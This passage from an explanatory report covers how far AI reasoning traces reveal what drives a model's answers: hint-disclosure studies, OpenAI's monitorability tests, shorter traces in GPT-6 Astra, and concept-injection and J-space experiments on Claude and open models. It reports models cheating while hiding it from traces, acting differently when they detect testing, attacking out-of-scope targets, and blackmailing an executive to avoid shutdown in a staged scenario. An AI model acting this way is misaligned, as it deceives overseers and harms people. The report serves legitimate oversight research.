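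Every model in the repeat disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the problem itself on the second attempt. When the author removed every question that a model ever got right without a hint, the typical gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 19. OpenAI's models got worse at disclosing hints between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, although the judge could read only summaries of their traces.

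*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a hint can shape the written reasoning without appearing in it, so a missing hint doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to give more weight to the evidence for option B. If the model then writes out that evidence and relies on it, the trace is a cause of the answer even though it never mentions the professor. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The models were fairly small and had no special training in reasoning, so the proportion may differ for R1 or Claude.

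*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes studying how a hint takes effect by rerunning the model from different points in its trace and measuring how each sentence changes the likely answers. This could distinguish a hint that causes one glaring mistake from one that slightly biases many steps. In either case, the trace omits something the reader would want to know, so it is a poor explanation of why the model chose its answer, even if it contains reasoning the model used.

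### What OpenAI's monitors could learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on 18 December 2025, defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. It might have to predict whether the first model cheated on a coding task, and the trace needs to contain only enough evidence for that prediction, rather than a complete explanation.

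OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
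- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. The monitor has to predict whether it happened.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged everything would catch all the cheating but clear none of the honest work, so it would score 0.

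In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer traces generally helped. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", with some weaknesses. For example, monitors did very poorly on one test of sycophancy.

The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint meaningfully. This helped the monitor, especially when the first trace was short. But it helped more when the monitor could read the new trace as well as the new answer, and OpenAI concludes that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user", who usually sees the answer but not the trace.

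Model size also mattered. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because more of its work is in the text. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

OpenAI also examined two large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability on average. Monitorability did decline on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, where traces became shorter during training and gave monitors less information. OpenAI has since released data and code from the study so that outsiders, including competitors, can run many of the tests, though some tests depend on private or restricted data.

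### Shorter traces in GPT-6 Astra

The decline became much clearer with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much monitors can learn from the trace compared with previous models. Astra tends to write shorter, less informative traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing.

Trace length accounts for most of the difference. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length from the two models, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others. In one of these two, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so they were more faithful than Sol's even though Astra's traces were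 less faithful.

Astra can also do much more without a trace. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. The 2025 position paper left this possibility open. If earlier models wrote out their reasoning because they needed to, a more capable model needs to do so less often.

OpenAI says the change was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. Some outsiders suspected that the model's design caused the change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts Fortune consulted worried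 less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping traces readable.

In September OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over what its trace contains. A later OpenAI study seems to give architecture a larger role in the overall decline in reasoning transparency. Inc. Russia reported in November that the study linked the decline to design decisions, training methods, growing ability and efforts to save computing power. The two statements can both be true, since they concern different changes, but the later one makes it harder to attribute the decline only to better models.

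### Why developers avoid grading the trace

OpenAI wants reasoning traces to reveal bad behaviour. It says it keeps its automated graders from seeing the traces during reinforcement learning, so the graders cannot penalise a trace that shows such behaviour.

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and says so in its reasoning trace, and a grader that reads the trace gives the output a low reward. The model can get a higher reward either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. The grader rewards both changes equally because the traces look the same to it. Over thousands of tasks, this could produce a model that cheats as much as before but no longer mentions it in its traces, and the developer would have lost the evidence it was looking for.

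OpenAI has not always followed its own rule. It disclosed that graders accidentally scored traces during some of the training for recent models, and presented evidence that this did not damage monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. For Astra, OpenAI says only that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct pressure of this kind.

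In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek deliberately graded some traces by having a safety model score the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content. DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning.

Training could make reasoning traces less revealing even if no grader reads them. OpenAI points out that length limits encourage a model to reason less, and that rewards for acceptable answers may steer it away from lines of reasoning that tend to lead to unacceptable answers.

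The danger comes from rewarding a trace for looking acceptable. Researchers who know what influenced an answer can instead reward the model for disclosing it, as Cheah and colleagues did with inserted words. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applies a similar approach to traces, testing three training methods that use planted changes to make a model's reasoning more revealing. A model trained this way loses reward for omitting a planted influence, but researchers have to know the influence in advance, which nobody does in ordinary use.

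### Does a trace have to be complete?

Many researchers now defend traces as evidence rather than as full explanations. On this view, a trace can help a monitor even if it leaves out much of how the model reached its answer. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, learned something important from one agent's written reasoning without having a full record of its computations.

AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs likely to provoke this behaviour, the model considered the question of scope in every reasoning trace, which a record of the attacks alone would not have shown. Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore treated Astra's low rates of misbehaviour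 in its tests as weak evidence about how well behaved the model is.

An admission in a trace is good evidence that something influenced the model, but the lack of one proves little because models often omit what influenced them. Some of these omissions concern what testers want to know. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic found signs in Claude's activations that the model recognized it was being tested, and that these signs were missing from its traces.

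An incomplete trace can make a monitor worse at catching violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to review records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when AISI added the full trace. It may have missed more because it accepted a plausible justification in the trace.

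The result conflicts with OpenAI's finding that traces nearly always help, and it should be treated with caution. OpenAI published the figures without giving the number of records or explaining why the monitor did worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. A monitor from another company might have been less easily persuaded. Exame cites other tests in which traces revealed problems that monitors missed when they saw only actions.

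"Informative" is therefore a reasonable standard for catching misbehaviour, provided that the monitor also checks the model's actions and doesn't treat a clean trace as proof that the model behaved well. It is too low a standard for an explanation, because a trace could give Li's doctor many sound clinical reasons for diagnosing reflux and omit the passing remark that had determined the diagnosis.

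Even the lower standard requires the model to write something down. In its September report, OpenAI says that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is also looking for evidence outside the trace, including in the model's activations.

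## Anthropic's tests of whether Claude can report its internal states

Researchers can check what a model says about itself against its activations if they know what the activations contain. One way to know is to add a concept to the activations themselves. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method, called concept injection, on Claude models and asked them whether they detected anything. A model that only imitates how people talk about their thoughts would have no way to tell whether he had added a concept, or which one.

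### How concept injection works

Lindsey's standard trial has four steps, shown here for the word "dust":

1. He gives Claude the prompt "Tell me about dust" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies. He does the same for 100 other words and subtracts their average. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that captures roughly what sets dust apart from other topics.
2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
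3. He adds the vector to the activations at the same layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply.

The extraction and the injection are both simple arithmetic:

$$v = h_{\text{dust}} - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h_{\text{dust}}$ stands for the activations for "dust", and $\bar{h}$ is the average for the other words. The injection changes the activations during the trial from $h$ to $h'$. Its strength is $\alpha$, and Lindsey tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

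To count as a success, the reply has to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and then name the concept or something close to it. The claim has to come first because steered models tend to talk about whatever the researcher has added. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the version of Claude steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly, by which point anybody reading the conversation could have noticed the obsession too.

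Lindsey counts an accurate report that draws on an internal state as introspection only if the model also recognises that it is in that state. For example, researchers might stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural opening, and finish with "love" because of the stimulation, without first recognising its internal state.

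To avoid this problem, Lindsey asks the model whether it detects a thought, since an urge to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". But a "yes" is only indirect evidence that the model recognizes the thought, and Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't shown this recognition inside the model.

### The "all caps" trial

In one trial, Lindsey made a vector for text in capital letters by recording Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Without the vector, the model reported detecting no injected thought. With the vector added, it immediately reported what appeared to be one and linked it to loudness or shouting.

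The model made this claim before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Something in its activations must have led to the claim.

In the same reply, Claude described the thought as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey says these details may be embellishments encouraged by the prompt, and that the experiment can verify only that Claude detected and named the concept. A user would have no way to tell the verifiable part of the reply from the rest.

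### How often Claude detected the concept

Lindsey chose the all-capitals example because it worked well. When he injected the concepts for 50 ordinary words, including "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes", Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models never falsely claimed to detect a concept in 100 control trials without an injection.

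Guessing doesn't easily explain this result, because a model that said yes at random would also have done so in the control trials and would rarely have named the right word. Still, Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about 10 successes, and choosing the best combination probably inflates that rate.

Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, and at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When the injection was weak, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes the concept still influenced its denial. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response. In one trial with "vegetables", the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

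Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept before recognising it. In one reply, it denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state using the word "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model could have noticed the odd word in its own text.

Lindsey also tested whether injection made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. Another test checked whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it mention the concept. Lindsey changed the instructions so that the model would talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

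Detecting an injection and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. When Lindsey injected random vectors, which had no intended meaning, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only when the vectors were much larger. It said the thoughts were about things like mirrors or Pennsylvania, with no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made up these topics, even if it did detect a disturbance.

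The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection. A user who asks Claude a general question about its state is therefore unlikely to get an introspective answer.

### The effect of post-training

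Developers use *post-training* to turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Models without this training often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials, and none did better with an injection than without one. Post-training therefore seems important to the ability, or at least to expressing it.

Training can suppress a model's reports about its internal states. Some older Claude models were reluctant to discuss theirs, and unreleased versions trained to avoid refusals did better, though some of these also made many false claims. A low score may therefore reflect how willing a model is to answer as well as what it can detect.

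Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, performed best. Anthropic takes this as a sign that introspection may improve as models become more capable. The evidence is weak, because performance among the other models was not closely related to capability, and the models differed in many other ways. Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so the results don't cover that model or any later Anthropic model.

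### Telling a thought from the text

An injected concept might make a model hallucinate that it has read the word. To check, Lindsey gave models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept such as "bread" while they processed it. He asked them in one version of the task what word they thought about when reading the sentence, and in another to repeat the sentence exactly.

Every model could name the injected concept and still copy the sentence correctly at rates well above chance, so the injection had not replaced the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since earlier research had shown that models represent abstract ideas separately from the words they read. The more interesting result is that a question about "thoughts" led the models to draw on the injected concept. Performance dropped considerably when he removed an instruction to answer immediately,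 so the ability may depend on how he phrased the request.

### Disowning a word

Developers can write the start of a model's reply for it, a technique called *prefilling*. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read about a crooked painting, and prefilled the answer "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called it an accident.

Claude could have reached this answer by noticing that bread had nothing to do with the painting. To test whether Claude also used its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while Claude was processing the sentence about the painting, before it reached the prefilled word. Claude then often said it had intended the word.

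Injecting a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply. Claude therefore seemed to compare the prefilled word with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say. Unlike the other tests, this one didn't ask the model to look for an injected thought, which suggests that models may make such checks in ordinary conversation. The effect was strongest when the injection was slightly past the middle of the model. Injections at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect, so Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

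The experiment also shows how a report that draws on an internal state can mislead. Lindsey planted evidence in Claude's activations that it had intended to say "bread", which led Claude to say that it had meant to. In one case, Claude also invented a reason, claiming to have thought of a short story in which the word followed a line about the painting.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. He then measured how closely its activations matched the vector for aquariums.

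The match was closer when he told the model to think about aquariums, but it was usually above the baseline even when he told the model not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. All the models showed this pattern. In Opus 4.1, the concept had faded to the baseline by the final layer, so the model could represent the concept without visibly affecting the sentence it was writing.

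This experiment doesn't test self-reports, and Lindsey says the ability may not require introspection. It matters here because it shows that a model can keep a concept active on request without writing about it, so someone who read only the output would not know the concept was there.

### Limits of the injection tests

Concept injection never occurs in training or ordinary use, so it is unclear how the results apply to normal conversations. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and a vector he labelled "dust" may represent more than dust in the model. He stresses that models still usually fail to introspect.

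The mechanism could also be quite simple. Lindsey suggests the model may have an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Such a detector could let the model report that something was unusual without giving it any general view of its own reasoning. He thinks the most mundane explanation of his results is that the model has several narrow mechanisms. Researchers who repeated the test on open-weight models have proposed rival explanations.

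Identifying an injected concept is also much simpler than explaining an answer. In the injection tests, the model has to identify one concept that a researcher has made unusually strong. To explain a diagnosis, it would have to find the relevant influences among everything else in its activations and say how they led to the answer. The tests show that some reports depend on internal states, but they don't test whether Claude can explain its answers in this way.

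### How the J-space is found

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the internal contents that Claude could put into words if something prompted it to, rather than injecting a concept and asking about it.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a result changes when each number that went into it changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

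$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and token positions. The model normally turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then scoring tokens the same way gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model say.

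Averaging across prompts matters because a calculation on one prompt would mix the words Claude could say with the words it was about to say in response to that prompt. With the average, a word can rank highly even if Claude never writes it.

The lens gives every token its own pattern at each layer. The *J-space* consists of the activations that researchers can build by adding together a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. Its contents are most meaningful in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

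### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Anthropic's researchers tried the same kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The swap made the corresponding new answer the model's top choice in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The words in the lens were therefore often part of how the model reached its answer.

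Similar swaps changed what Claude reported. The researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

Part of this result follows from the method, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether information about the same concept elsewhere in the activations could affect the report equally well. They made concept vectors using Lindsey's method, split each into parts inside and outside the J-space, and scaled all the changes to the same size.

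| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Patterns taken directly from the lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part of a typical concept vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variation but most of its effect on the report. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the effect of the part outside the J-space fell to zero.

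They then adapted Lindsey's injected-thought test. When they injected nothing but began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the topic Claude was most likely to name was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while Claude read the question. When they injected "lightning" at that point instead, Claude named lightning, and the method worked for most of the concepts they tried. These success rates aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the reply already claimed a detection and Claude only had to name the concept.

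The researchers also identified a small group of *attention heads*, components that move information between token positions, that seemed to specialise in passing on J-space contents. When they switched off these heads, Claude reported the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate. This is better evidence of how a report draws on internal states than the answers alone.

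### What Claude can and cannot report

If a model's reports depend mainly on the J-space, it may use information that it can't readily describe. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a passage in Spanish. They asked Claude, in separate prompts, to name the language, answer questions that depended on it, or continue the passage, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

Claude now said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude therefore named the language using information at least partly separate from the information that determined which language it wrote in. A report can depend on Claude's internal state and still be wrong about what is producing its text.

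Claude can sometimes bring information into the J-space when it needs to report it. For example, it can break lines of text at the right width, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed Claude's answer but not where it broke lines. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can retrieve the information, but the copy it reports may not be the one that guides its writing.

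The way Claude adds 36 and 59 could be another example. If its two parallel paths work automatically and mostly outside the J-space, Claude might be unable to describe them even though it can explain carrying the 1. The J-space does contain some arithmetic results. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. These results don't explain how the model performed each addition or multiplication.

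Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text. Claude could still write fluently and classify the sentiment of a passage, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the patterns across the widest range of layers. Removal did much less damage on mathematics problems if the model wrote out its steps. The researchers suggest that writing lets Claude store in the text what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This fits the evidence that reasoning traces are most informative when a model needs them to do the task.

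### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. For example, it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to connect them. It also lists words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together with no indication of how the model used each one. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into whole sentences, but with a greater risk of confabulation.

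Even so, the lens can reveal things a model's output leaves out. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the patterns associated with recognising a test.

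Reading the J-space doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but finding nothing there can't show that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass it.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company has published code for the main methods and worked with Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, on a demonstration that uses open-weight models.

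### Information flow and consciousness

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the idea that information becomes conscious when a shared channel makes it available to many parts of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, because many parts of Claude can use its contents. In one experiment, the same swap in the J-space, from France to China, changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

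Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience. The experiments concern access because they show where information goes inside Claude and what it affects, which would be the same whether or not Claude felt anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how access relates to experience. *J-Space*, an explanatory article published on Hugging Face, also says that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

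The similarity to the brain is also partial. In the brain, the workspace relies on signals that loop back between regions, whereas information in Claude moves forward through the layers each time it produces a token. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Lindsey.

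When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space, Claude described its stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Its language changed in the same way when it described how another person might feel while waiting for bad news. The J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general, so Claude's vivid descriptions of an inner life are weak evidence that it has one.

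## Repeating Anthropic's test on open models

Only Anthropic can add a vector to Claude's activations, so outsiders can't check whether Claude Opus 4.1 detects and names about a fifth of injected concepts. Several groups have instead tried concept injection on open-weight models, and most saw the same basic effect. They disagree about what causes it and whether to call it introspection.

### Noticing an injection without recognising it

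In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, repeated the test on an especially large scale, with nearly 88,000 injection trials. They injected Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns into Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They scored detection and naming separately, whereas Lindsey's measure of success combined them.

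| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in trials without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen claimed to detect more than half of the injections at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most about one time in seven, whatever the layer. The detection rates leave out incoherent replies, which became common at high injection strengths. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the samples are small, and a model that gave false alarms 9% of the time could still give none in 30 trials.

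When the models guessed wrong, both fell back on concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If they had partly recognised the concept, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". "Apple" was by far the most common wrong guess in Qwen, and "dog" ranked high in both models. "Apple" may be Qwen's default noun, since Qwen answers with it 97% of the time when told simply to name a word. That can't fully explain the guesses, because Llama almost never says "apple" in reply to the same request. Lederman and Mahowald leave the question open.

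They hypothesized that the models detect only that something is unusual, and that they name the injected concept correctly because steered models generally tend to talk about it. They tested this by trying to change detection and naming independently.

In one experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept itself, for example "Bread". This helped naming more than detection at every layer in both models. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. The gain in naming is unsurprising, since the model could see the word. More usefully, the word without an injection never led either model to claim a detection.

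In another experiment, run only on Qwen, the injection stopped at the end of the question, so it wasn't steering the model during the reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection had been at a middle or late layer. This suggests that, at those layers, Qwen detects an injection before it identifies the concept. Consistent with this, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

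This is good evidence for two mechanisms, but it has one gap. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts at earlier layers, stopping the injection early did not significantly affect naming. Those layers include the ones where Qwen's detections look most genuine on other tests, so naming there may rely less on continued injection than their hypothesis implies.

They compare the result to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice something about their own minds and then make up an explanation for it.

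### Do injections just make models say yes?

Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found little sign that injection makes a model say yes to plain factual questions whose answer is no. But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when they asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where Qwen mostly passed that test, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

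At the layers that passed, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it made any of these absurd claims, so it does seem to detect some injections. But the 53.9% in the table comes from the same layer as the claims about the hands and the cow, and part of it is probably just a tendency to say yes.

Other attempts have been less successful. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong forum post, reports no case that met Lindsey's strict definition. The injections may have been at the wrong layers. One of the post's sweeps seems to have covered layers 70, 90 and 100, while Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from the same model at layer 30. Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy*, argues that open-weight models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, because their reports don't show that they have read an internal state or recognised it as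 one. The post compares this to learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar objection from the researcher Godet. Godet found that injection pushed a Mistral model towards answering yes about as much when it was asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked whether it detected an injection. Godet later found above-chance detection on a task that didn't involve yes-or-no answers.

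Macar and colleagues, whose team includes Lindsey, tested the objection on Google's Gemma 3 27B by injecting the difference between two concepts and then its opposite. If a successful injection works by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, and "trees minus bread" pushes it towards yes, then "bread minus trees" must push it away, so at most one of the two can produce a detection. But Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that it was good at detecting. A single direction in the activations accounts for a good part of the difference between the concepts Gemma detects and those it misses, but it can't account for all of it.

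### The circuit in Gemma 3

The same study traced how Gemma gets from an injection to the word "yes". The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, where the model detected about 39% of them without false alarms. They then looked for features, as in the addition study, that changed with the injection and affected the answer. The path they found has three steps:

1. The injected vector activates features just after the point of injection, which the researchers call *evidence carriers*. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to a different kind of departure from normal. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to things like interjections in informal text.
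2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of features in later layers, called *gates*. When nobody has injected anything, the gates are active and push the model towards answering "no".
3. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the default "no" gives way and the model can report a detection.

To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts as usual but reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection made Gemma claim to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time.

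Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let it supply the topic, resetting the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming worked best when they injected the concept at late layers, and detection worked best when they injected it at middle layers. Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour that the two abilities are separate, and these findings about Gemma's internals largely support that.

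The circuit also resembles the anomaly detector that Lindsey had suggested as a simple explanation of his results. "Content-agnostic" describes the circuit's output, which is close to a yes or a no, better than the input to its gates, which depends heavily on the concept. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, so the detector seems to be much more sensitive to some concepts than to others.

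### When the ability appears in training

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. To find out what changes this, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from successive stages of training.

The score is the rate of detections minus the rate of false alarms, so a score above zero means the model can tell the two kinds of trial apart. After *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example replies, OLMo scored −11.5 points. After *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, it scored +9.8 and gave almost no false alarms.

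The score appears to depend on the comparison between replies. The researchers trained the supervised fine-tuned copy of OLMo on 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies, which raised its score to +14.4. Training it instead to imitate only the better reply from each pair gave a score of −13.5, and shuffling the preferences left the score close to zero. The subject of the pairs made little difference, since every subject area they tried was enough on its own and none was essential.

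These gains are modest. Even after the researchers' own training, OLMo both detected and named the concept in only 7% of injection trials. But the gains suggest that the ability is a by-product of ordinary assistant training, because developers weren't trying to teach it.

The same training may also hide the ability, as it seemed to in some older Claude models, because models that learn to refuse requests often learn to deny having thoughts too. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern responsible for Gemma's refusals, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose to 7.3% of control trials.

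### A denial that the activations contradict

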